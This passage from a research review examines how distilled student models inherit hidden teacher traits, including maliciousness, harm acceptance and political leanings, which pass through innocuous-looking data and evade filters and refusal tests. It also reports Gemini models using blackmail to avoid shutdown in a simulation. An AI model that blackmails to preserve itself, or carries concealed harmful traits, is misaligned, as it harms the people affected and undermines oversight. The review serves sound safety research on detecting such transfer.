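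Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. The table shows how often student models with a rank-32 adapter named a wolf when their teacher model preferred wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
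| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the student trained with that column's prompt scores highest. A checker who tested the first student with an empty prompt would see 12.9% and probably conclude that it had inherited nothing.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, ask how the signal builds up. For each list they compute a preference gap:

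G = log P(list | trait prompt) − average of log P(list | neutral prompt)

The average of G over the lists that the teacher writes is a mean KL divergence between the teacher with its trait prompt and the same model with neutral prompts, so it is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the teacher's lists. For single lists, the correlation between the gap and the student's next move towards the trait was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when the researchers sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation between gap and drift after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

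Liu and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that penalises the student for moving along the trait direction during training. With a malicious teacher, it cut Qwen's malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. It works only for traits the developer has named in advance.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Divergence tokens are places in the text, drift is what accumulates in the student, and the adapter results concern the conditions under which enough accumulates to change behaviour. The accounts differ mainly on how much to worry. Calling the effect an "artefact" suggests that developers can avoid it by training all the weights, and two groups did find that this works. But adapters are common, including in commercial fine-tuning services, and Madl's image classifier had no adapter at all. I think training all the weights lowers the risk for simple preferences in models of this size,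 but doesn't guarantee that they won't carry over.

### More data and other model families

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* found that a teacher's preference is easier to identify in the student when there are more lists. After subtracting the reference student's result, the teacher's favorite animal stood out above every other animal for 2 of 16 preferences with 1,000 lists, and for 14 with 40,000. With small samples, the animal that stood out was often a relative of the right one, such as a lion when the teacher loved tigers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise found that among the 30 traits it compared, related ones cluster.

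When the researchers held training at 60,000 rows and varied only how many were distinct, more distinct lists produced a stronger trait. The derivation suggests this is because each new prompt adds rows to J, and more rows determine more of d. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a direction from noisy measurements, where an error barely noticeable in one gradient can dominate the result of many.

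The same pattern held for a teacher with an "evil" system prompt. Other language models judged 2.0% of the reference student's answers unsafe. For the evil teacher's students, they judged 10.7% unsafe after training on 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. Human reviewers saw a similar rise. Yet the students were as likely as before to begin replies to harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry", so a standard refusal test could have missed the change. A pilot study on a tenth of the data could also have missed it.

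When the teacher comes from another model family, the two models no longer share a starting point, and the effect often disappears. Liu and colleagues tried every pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, with 10,000 lists each. Qwen gave owl answers 10.4% of the time after training on Qwen's lists, but only 1.0% after Llama's and 2.1% after Gemma's. The rate of malicious answers was 45.2% with Qwen as both teacher and student, and no higher than 0.9% in any pairing across families.

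With more data, some traits do transfer between different models. In the scaling study, the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of model names from its lists. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of these lists came to rank GPT as its most likely identity. All five identities they tested reached first place, after between 20,000 and 100,000 examples, though animal and plant preferences transferred more weakly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes evidence of transfer between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

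Madl suggests one way this could happen. Separately trained models learn similar relations between words, so a teacher that favours a name also shifts the probabilities of related words. The student can pick up the preference from those shifts. When Madl removed a name from the training loss, the student's probability of producing it still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average.

### Harmful teachers and on-policy distillation

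Real distillation rarely uses lists of numbers. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then distilled them into well-behaved students using harmless everyday prompts. They filtered any harmful answers out of the teachers' text. The table gives the share of coherent but harmful answers for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four teachers.

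| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Teachers | 83.3% |
| Students fine-tuned on the teacher's text | 57.6% |
| Students matching the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% |
| Students of on-policy distillation | 67.2% |

The last row is the most surprising, because those students trained only on text that they wrote themselves. To test whether the teacher was simply rewarding the occasional harmful answer that any model produces, Askin and colleagues deleted a Qwen3-14B student's harmful answers before each update. This removed 15–20% of the text, but the student became just as harmful.

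They also tested using different models as the teacher and the writer of the text. When the teacher had become harmful as a medical tutor and the writer had become harmful when summarising sports, the student gave harmful answers 51.7% of the time, almost the same as with text from the medical model (52.8%). With the two roles reversed, the figure was 12.8%. The teacher determined where the student misbehaved, and the choice of data mostly affected how much. Mathematics prompts, for example, transferred far less harm than everyday ones.

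Even so, the mathematics experiments include the case that is hardest to detect by inspecting data. Askin and colleagues used a dataset's own correct solutions as the text, and the harmful teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The students still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time, about three times the original model's rate.

### Why reading the data cannot certify the student

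A reader of those solutions would find only correct mathematics. The teacher did write the number lists, but its trait is still very hard to see in them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher that prefers pandas from ordinary lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A filter for suspicious content has little to detect in such data, and a large laboratory's filters have also failed on more ordinary text.

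Better tools can recover some information about what a dataset would teach. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* searches for words that describe it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients a dataset produces correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which could help an auditor who already has a vector to look for. A positive result from such a tool is a good reason to reject a dataset, but a negative result doesn't rule out that the student picked up a trait, because what it learns also depends on its starting weights, the adapter, the system prompt and the amount of data. For example, lists from one malicious Qwen teacher made a Qwen student malicious but left a Gemma student almost unchanged.

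The check therefore has to test the student after it has trained on the full dataset, compare it with a reference student, and use both the system prompt from training and other system prompts. Examining the student's weights can also help. Amjith and colleagues project the changes in a student's adapter onto the directions that represent different words, a method they call a weight lens, which needs no training data. Among 12,688 English words, the method ranked the hidden trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.

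That works for traits that one word can name. Madl also studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, and removed the words that signal agreement or correction from the training loss. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected the transfer. For such traits, he recommends controlling the training process, starting with a record of which teacher the student learned from.

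## Opinions and attitudes to harm passed on through ordinary task answers

Developers distil models to make them better at real tasks, so they usually train them on exam answers and worked solutions rather than the lists of numbers that are convenient for experiments. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether values also pass through ordinary task answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher models the opinions of particular groups of Americans. This is a different team from the one that measured drift in number lists. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen gave their teachers a tendency to accept or avoid harm to people when a goal is at stake. The teachers in both studies then answered ordinary questions, mostly about science, mathematics and common sense, and student models trained on the answers.

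In both studies, teacher and student were different models with different starting weights. The derivation for number lists applies only when the two share starting weights, so it does not predict transfer here.

### Teachers trained in opposite directions

In both studies, the researchers train two copies of one model towards opposite traits and have both copies answer the same questions. They then train two copies of a student model, one on each set of answers, and compare the two students.

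This isolates provenance because most other influences cancel out. Let s₀ be the student's score on some test before training, and let c be the change that training on such answers causes whoever the teacher is. Let h₊ and h₋ be the changes that come from the two teachers' traits. If these effects simply add up, then

score with one teacher = s₀ + c + h₊

score with the opposite teacher = s₀ + c + h₋

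difference = h₊ − h₋

Both students have the same base model, questions and training method, so these don't contribute to the difference between them. If neither student picks up its teacher's trait, the difference is zero apart from chance. Comparing one student with a reference student also cancels these shared factors but leaves only one trait's effect, so using two teachers with opposed traits usually gives a larger signal for the same number of test questions.

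The design has two weaknesses. A gap of ten points could mean that each student moved five points, or that one moved ten and the other did not move, and distinguishing these cases requires a reference student. Any other difference between the two teachers, such as longer answers or a habit of picking the first option, also counts towards the gap as if it were part of the trait.

In a pilot, Tang and Yen tried to give a teacher undesirable personality traits by training it to agree or disagree with short statements. The teacher then chose the harmful option in 74% of test scenarios, compared with 47% for the untouched model. But a control trained in the same format, on statements unrelated to safety or personality, reached 65%, so the format alone reproduced about two thirds of the increase. Tang and Yen then switched to scenarios in which both teachers see the same text and their training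 differs only in which ending it rewards.

### Teaching a model one group's opinions

Liu and colleagues took the opinions for their experiment from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions and the answers different groups of Americans gave. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained the teachers on half of the questions, each in 25 reworded versions, and held out the rest.

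The agreement score measures which group a model resembles:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the same for the second group. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 54 questions, the Republican answer to 36 and some other answer to 10, its agreement with Democrats is 54/90, or 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the model gives the two groups' answers equally often.

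A small imbalance in the training data is enough to make a teacher model partisan. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 after fine-tuning on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers, and 0.26 after one with 40%. Liu and colleagues used pairs of models like these as teachers for all three comparisons. They also varied the training, using fine-tuning alone or following it with DPO, reinforcement learning, or both in either order.

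Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three task sets:

- WinoGrande tests common sense. The model reads a sentence with a gap, such as one about a laptop that would not fit into a bag because something was too large, and picks one of two numbered options to fill it.
- MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, with four lettered options.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, which the model solves in its own words.

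Three small student models learned from these answers. For WinoGrande and MMLU, they learned only the option the teacher chose, a single number or letter. For GSM8K, they learned the whole solution. The data contained no questions about opinions and no mention of demographic groups.

### Small gaps between the students

The preference gap is the agreement score of the student whose teacher favoured the first group, minus the score of the student whose teacher favoured the second. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with the teachers' gap for comparison.

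| Model | Questions covered in the teachers' training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The students inherited between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap on the covered questions, and between 3% and 13% on the others. With 100 party questions in each set, a one-point gap is roughly one answer.

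Each student figure in the table is an average over 45 pairs of students, which makes small gaps easier to trust. When Liu and colleagues retrained their party-opinion models with different random seeds, agreement typically varied by about 4 points. If the students vary as much, an average over 45 pairs has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The gaps for Llama and OLMo are well above that, but Qwen's could be due to chance.

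Liu and colleagues also averaged the gaps by training recipe, by demographic comparison, by student and by task set, and every average was positive. All four breakdowns sort the same 135 pairs of students, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The breakdowns also show that the teacher's recipe mattered. Teachers trained with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning passed on the most, and those trained with DPO after fine-tuning passed on the least, even though Liu and colleagues had chosen teachers with similar agreement scores.

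A larger worry is that the students may have learned a preference for certain option numbers instead of an opinion. On WinoGrande, option 1 is correct 51% of the time, but individual teachers chose it anywhere from 13% to 95% of the time, and the two teachers in one religion pair differed by 65 percentage points. The evangelical answer has the higher number on 67% of the covered religion questions, and the teachers that favoured evangelical answers chose option 1 less often than their opposites did. A student that learned only to prefer option 2 would therefore look more evangelical.

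Liu and colleagues reply that the gap was also positive with MMLU, where the opposed teachers chose the four letters about equally often, and with GSM8K, which has no answer options. This is a fair answer to the objection that number habits explain all of the transfer, but it doesn't show how much of it they explain, because the averages in the table include the WinoGrande students.

When Liu and colleagues also listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the opinion training usually reversed too. The teachers had apparently learned more about which number to give than about which view to hold. A preference that depends on the order of the options is hardly stable, so these experiments are better evidence that something about how a teacher answers passes through task data than that its politics do. Testing the students with the options in both orders, and counting only the answers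 that stayed the same, would have distinguished the two.

### Neutral models with different histories

A model's agreement score also doesn't show how easily its answers change under pressure. Liu and colleagues measured this with a flip rate:

flip rate = (answers that switch from the model's own side to the other side) / (answers that were on its own side before the pressure)

The researchers built 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different training histories on party questions and put each under several kinds of pressure. The table shows versions that went through two stages of training and ended up neutral, with agreement between 0.4 and 0.6. A model's own side is the group it agreed with more, even if only slightly.

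| Leaning after the first stage | Told to give the other side's answer | Shown the other side's answer, sometimes with an endorsement | Fine-tuned on 40 examples of the other side's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 58% | 21% | 27% |
| Republican | 7% | 4% | 28% |
| Democratic | 5% | 1% | 39% |

All of these models would pass a check for political balance. Adding one line to the prompt to disregard earlier instructions shifted more than half of the answers from models that had always been neutral, but very few from models that had started out partisan.

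The exact percentages are uncertain because the three rows are based on only three, two and four models. In the first row, the rates for the plain instruction were 83%, 65% and 26%. But the pattern held across all 297 versions of each of three base models, where the instruction flipped 33% to 38% of answers when the first stage had been neutral and 5% to 17% when it had been partisan.

A model may have a low flip rate because heavy training on one-sided answers has stopped it responding to the rest of the prompt, rather than because its opinions are firmly held. The last column of the table fits this explanation, since a little further training moved the formerly partisan models at least as much as the others.

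A student could therefore match its teacher's agreement score and still be much more or less likely to change its position under pressure. Liu and colleagues applied these pressures only to the models they trained on opinions, not the distilled students, so it remains unknown whether resistance to pressure also carries over.

### Accepting harm to reach a goal

Tang and Yen tested harm avoidance, a trait with clearer consequences than a survey answer. They measured it with *ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark by Simhi and colleagues in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, an AI in charge of a delivery fleet can halve delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoidance rate is the share of such scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. A control set puts only property at risk to distinguish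 concern for people from a general aversion to risk, since a model that avoids all risk does badly on it.

The main teachers were two versions of Qwen3-32B, trained on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, Tang and Yen pushed each model's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it learned to give the intended one despite the push. The harm-avoidance rate was 56.3% for the harm-avoiding teacher, 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher and 50.6% for the original model. The teachers' scores on knowledge tests barely changed.

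Tang and Yen then gave the teachers 16,364 science and technical questions. They kept the 6,943 questions that both opposed teachers, the original model and a control each answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer per question from each teacher. Every student saw the same questions with correct final answers, and the data contained no refusals or harmful requests. The trait therefore could not pass to students through a teacher's wrong answers, which Liu and colleagues had left in their data.

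The students came from three other models. The table gives their harm-avoidance rates in percent, with the gap between the two opposed students in percentage points.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

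The three reference students, which learned from the original teacher, all avoided harm more often after training than before. Comparing a student before and after training can therefore get the direction of a teacher's effect wrong. Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, so a developer who made only that comparison would conclude that this teacher had made them safer. But they avoided harm less often than the reference students, by about 6 and 17 points.

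These gaps are large next to the teachers' own gap of 31.4 points, though partly by chance. Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen and Granite students with two more random seeds, which gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over three seeds are about 23 points for Qwen and 20 for Granite, or roughly three quarters and three fifths of the teachers' gap. The gap between students was statistically significant in every run.

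The students' reasoning differs less than their choices. In the delivery scenario, both Granite students listed similar costs and benefits, including the risk of injuries and damage to the company's reputation. The student of the harm-accepting teacher then pointed out that leading companies had already accepted such risks, and chose the faster routes. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher called even a 5% chance of injury a significant ethical concern and kept the slower routes.

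The students inherited general caution, an unwanted side of the trait, along with the intended side. When only property was at risk, Granite's harm-accepting student went ahead in 92.7% of scenarios and its harm-avoiding student in 81.7%. Their teachers differed by almost the same amount, at 97.8% and 87.0%.

### Weaker transfer from Mistral teachers

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with opposed versions of Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model. These teachers differed by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen teachers, but they passed on far less. The gap between students of the opposed teachers was 13.6 points for Qwen, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Among the Qwen students, the reference student scored below both of the others instead of between them. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

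How closely the teacher and student are related doesn't explain these results. Ministral comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers, yet it inherited more from the Qwen teachers. In the opinion experiments of Liu and colleagues, OLMo students inherited at least as much from the Llama teachers as Llama students did. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* leaves open what, apart from the amount of data, determines how strongly traits transfer between different models, and warns against relying on a mismatch between them as a safeguard.

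### Looking for the trait in the text

The correct solutions contain nothing that a reader would recognise as an attitude to harm, so Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens. They counted a token only if the teacher that wrote the answer ranked it first at that position and the opposite teacher ranked a different token first. About 2% of tokens qualified.

Many of these tokens are ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. "How" was a divergence token 35% of the times it occurred in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. For "hold", the figure was 39% for the harm-avoiding teacher and zero for the other. None of the forty most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher was related to safety. A keyword filter would find nothing to remove, and deleting every "how" would also delete many occurrences on which the teachers agreed.

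To test whether these positions carry the trait, Tang and Yen trained new students on the full answers but left the divergence tokens out of the training loss, so the students read those tokens without learning to produce them. For comparison, they trained other students with the same number of random positions left out of the loss. The table gives the percentage-point gap in harm avoidance between the opposed teachers' students.

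| Student | Nothing left out | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

For Granite, leaving out the divergence tokens removed more than half of the gap, and the remaining gap was well below the smallest gap in its three ordinary runs. The result for Qwen is less clear because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of 18.7 points with nothing left out. Accuracy on new exam questions hardly changed in either model.

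In number lists, the same procedure had removed most of the transfer. The difference may be because divergence tokens are defined only by each teacher's first choice. If one teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, both rank it first, so it is not a divergence token. But over thousands of answers, the word will appear at different rates in the two teachers' outputs, which their students are trained on. Masking leaves many small differences like this in place.

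Paraphrasing did not remove the trait either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite all the answers, then trained each student on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student avoided harm more often than the harm-accepting teacher's student. Qwen2.5-7B's rewrites kept more than 90% of the words from the divergence positions, and about two thirds of those words were still divergence tokens in the new text, compared with between 6% and 12% of words picked at random.

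The rewriting model also influenced the results. After training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.4 points above its starting level if Granite had rewritten them, and 10.1 points below it if Ministral had. A developer who paraphrases data to clean it may in effect be adding a second teacher, which needs the same checks as the first.

The trait also passed through on-policy distillation, as with the harmful teachers that Askin and colleagues trained. After training this way on the 6,943 questions, Qwen students avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite students, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps of about 7 and 9 points are much smaller than those from the teachers' own answers, but they appeared in all three runs of each model.

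The reference students here scored 35.5% and 39.5%, so for Qwen nearly all of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher. The opposed pair alone could not have shown this. Granite's accuracy on new exam questions also fell below its starting level in all nine of its runs, so it picked up some of the teachers' attitudes without gaining the skill that distillation is supposed to provide.

### Safety training after distillation

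Tang and Yen tested whether a developer could train away an inherited trait. They trained students of the original and harm-accepting teachers with DPO on 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. One version used general safety conversations, and the other used newly written management scenarios in the style of the test. The table shows harm-avoidance rates in percent.

| Student | Teacher | Before DPO | After general DPO | After targeted DPO |
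|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

DPO made every student more careful but did not remove the teacher's influence. For Granite, the gap between the two students shrank from about 17 points to 7 or 8. For Qwen, the gap hardly shrank, and the harm-accepting teacher's student was less careful after either kind of DPO than the other student was before DPO.

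Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from the same safety dataset nearly closed the gap, but it left all four students choosing the safe option less than 8% of the time and complying with far more harmful requests than before. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove success without a check of how safe the students are.

Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between the methods when they tried to undo opinions. Fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture returned even very partisan models to neutral. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to their starting positions, and extreme models returned to neutral only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side. DPO may be a poor way to erase a model's preferences, whether learned directly or inherited.

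Changing the data worked better. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, Qwen's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result of training on the original teacher alone. Granite needed three quarters of the answers replaced. This is also good evidence that the trait came from the harm-accepting teacher, because it weakened as that teacher's share of the data fell while the questions stayed the same.

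### What a standard safety test would have found

Developers often check the safety of a new model with refusal benchmarks, which measure how often it complies with harmful requests. Tang and Yen used two, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. Higher is safer in the first column of figures, and lower is safer in the other two.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoidance | Complied on HarmBench | Complied on SORRY-Bench |
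|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 35.3 | 12.5 | 34.1 |
| Original teacher | 45.6 | 21.0 | 48.9 |
| Harm-accepting teacher | 31.0 | 20.5 | 42.1 |
| Harm-avoiding teacher | 58.7 | 22.0 | 40.7 |
| Original teacher, then general DPO | 52.1 | 7.0 | 30.7 |
| Harm-accepting teacher, then general DPO | 39.3 | 4.0 | 23.0 |

A developer who looked only at HarmBench would see that distillation had made the model more compliant, by about the same amount whichever teacher was used. They would not see that one student accepts harm in 69% of management scenarios and another in 41%. After general DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's student appears safer than the other on both refusal tests but is still almost 13 points worse at avoiding harm.

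The other students show no consistent pattern. Ministral's harm-accepting student complied more often than its harm-avoiding student on both benchmarks, but which of Granite's two students complied more often depended on the benchmark.

The opposed Qwen teachers also hardly differed on the refusal benchmarks, complying with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so faithful students should not differ much either, and the benchmarks are not at fault. A refusal test measures whether a model helps a user who asks for something harmful, while *ManagerBench* measures what it does when its task is legitimate but doing it well causes harm as a side effect. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that two standard tests of social bias, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, gave much the same scores whatever mixture of opinions a model had learned. A check for inheritance has to include a test on which the parents differ,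 which is hard to find if nobody knows in advance what is unusual about a parent.

The inherited attitude also had some effect on how the students used software tools. On PropensityBench, where the safe tool keeps failing and a harmful alternative is available, Granite's harm-accepting student used the harmful tool in 74.7% of the scenarios in which it called any tool, compared with 68.1% for its harm-avoiding student. For Qwen the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%, but distillation had reduced those students' tool use so much that they called a tool in only 37% and 17% of scenarios. The Granite result depends on counting a scenario as safe when the model abandons it. If abandoned scenarios count as failures, the two Granite students are nearly equal under five of the six kinds of pressure.

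## Traits that Gemini models inherit from their teachers

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave a teacher a trait and then looked for it in the student. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in June 2026, instead examines three unwanted habits that Gemini models already had. Gemini often doubts that the year is 2026, resorts to blackmail in one contrived test, and expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. The first two habits depended mostly on which model had written the answers in the fine-tuning data. Deleting the most relevant examples from that data had almost no effect.

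### Why the team looked at fine-tuning

Chatbots usually go through three stages of training. In pretraining, a base model learns to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers, often written by another model. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers of its own.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that went through only pretraining and SFT. The tests measured how often each model refused harmless requests that look harmful, complied with harmful ones, chose wrongly in ethical dilemmas, and cheated on a programming task. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models. The two versions of each model scored similarly throughout, so the later training stages apparently changed little.

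This doesn't show how much of the behaviour comes from SFT and how much from pretraining, which both versions share. One reader of the post suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other model families, but the finding resembles what Bhatia and colleagues saw in small Llama and Qwen models, where fine-tuning set a model's values and the next stage changed them little.

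### The three traits and their scores

To measure date confusion, the team used 800 prompts asking models to summarise documents dated 2026. The score is the percentage of responses in which an automated grader finds doubt about the date, either in the answer or in the reasoning before it. The blogger jefftk gives examples from ordinary use in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. In one, Gemini leaned towards treating 2026 as "a prompt for predictions or a fictional setting". Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after writing at length about the date.

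The blackmail test is a modified version of a simulation from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) in which a model can use blackmail to prevent its own shutdown. The score is the percentage of runs in which a grader finds blackmail. In the original simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro used blackmail in 95% of runs.

The test for negative emotion comes from Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles, rejected every answer, and had another model rate the emotion in each response from 0 to 10. A polite apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, and an incoherent breakdown in capital letters scores 9 or 10. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, one of Google's open models, reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with below 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Google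 DeepMind's score for negative emotion is the average rating.

All three scores depend on automated graders. When Soligo and colleagues had a second model re-score 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within one point of the first model's. This rules out a lot of random error, but the two graders could still share a bias.

Only the blackmail test is clearly about values. Doubting the date is closer to a mistaken belief, and expressing distress may be only a way of talking. This distinction matters less for studying inheritance, because all three are measurable tendencies that a student model could get from its teacher.

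### Changing only the teacher

Using a method it calls post-training diffing, the team compared Gemini 3 Flash's training recipe, which produces the traits, with Olmo 3's, which does not. The recipes differ in base model, prompts and answers, and the team swapped these to see which ones matter. Olmo 3's training data is openly available.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and prepared four sets of answers. One set was the original Olmo answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model separately on each set, producing four student models. The students share a base model and prompts, so any difference between them comes from the answers or from chance.

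The student of Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the date and committed blackmail, while the student trained on the Olmo data largely did neither. The students of Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern, tending to score higher where their teachers did. These results are good evidence that the students' traits came from their teachers.

The students matched their teachers poorly. Teachers consistently showed more date confusion than their students, but the students blackmailed more often. A developer who tested only the teacher for blackmail would therefore underestimate how often the student does it.

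Olmo's own low blackmail score needs a different explanation. A model can avoid blackmail by deciding against it or by failing to notice the opportunity:

P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmail, given that it notices)

The finished Olmo model almost never noticed, so its score is weak evidence about its values. But the Gemini 3 Flash student of the Olmo data noticed only slightly less often than the other students and had the lowest blackmail rate when it did, so its training had changed how it acted after noticing.

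Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and then hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. Gemini's usual prompts may draw frustrated answers from the teacher, which the student then copies. They may also contain too little about how to handle rejection, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining. Training on Gemini's prompts with another model's answers could help separate these possibilities, but the team did not try it.

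The base model mattered too, because Olmo's base scored well below Gemini's after training on Olmo data. Soligo and colleagues found smaller differences between the base models of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo. In their tests, Gemma's later training increased distress, while Qwen's and Olmo's reduced it. Given a neutral opening, the finished Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and Olmo.

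### Swapping answers and deleting prompts

To find out which answers carried date confusion and blackmail, the team mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's. It began with random mixtures. If a trait grows in proportion to the share p of answers that come from Gemini, then

score(p) = (1 − p) · score(all Olmo) + p · score(all Gemini)

Date confusion followed this line closely. Blackmail was noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers was enough to produce it.

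The team then chose prompts by content. A grader found 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 where at least one answer involved role-play. For each subset, the team either replaced the answers with the other model's or deleted the prompts, then retrained. The pattern was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the role-play prompts.

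| Answers on the chosen prompts | Answers on all the other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present, almost unchanged |
| Olmo's | Olmo's | Absent |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |

Switching the 734 date-related answers removed the date confusion, whereas switching 734 answers at random should close only about 7% of the gap in date confusion between the all-Gemini and all-Olmo students. Deleting the date-related prompts, as a data filter would, did not remove the confusion.

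The team describes these subsets as both sufficient and necessary. They are sufficient because Gemini's answers on the date prompts produce date confusion even when Olmo's answers fill the rest of the data. But they are not necessary in the usual sense, because the other 9,266 Gemini answers can produce the trait on their own. Olmo's answers on the date prompts remove the trait, presumably by showing the student how to handle a date without doubting it. After a deletion the student has no such examples, and the team says related behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap. The team had seen the same thing when it removed examples of negative emotion from Gemini's own fine-tuning data.

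This makes a trait's source harder to find. A checker who deleted the date prompts and saw no change might conclude that the prompts had nothing to do with date confusion, although they can cause it by themselves. Common data attribution methods, which try to trace a behaviour to particular training examples, have the same weakness because they usually estimate the effect of removing only a few examples. If any 500 of 5,000 similar answers are enough to teach a habit, removing 100 will make no difference, and each answer will appear harmless.

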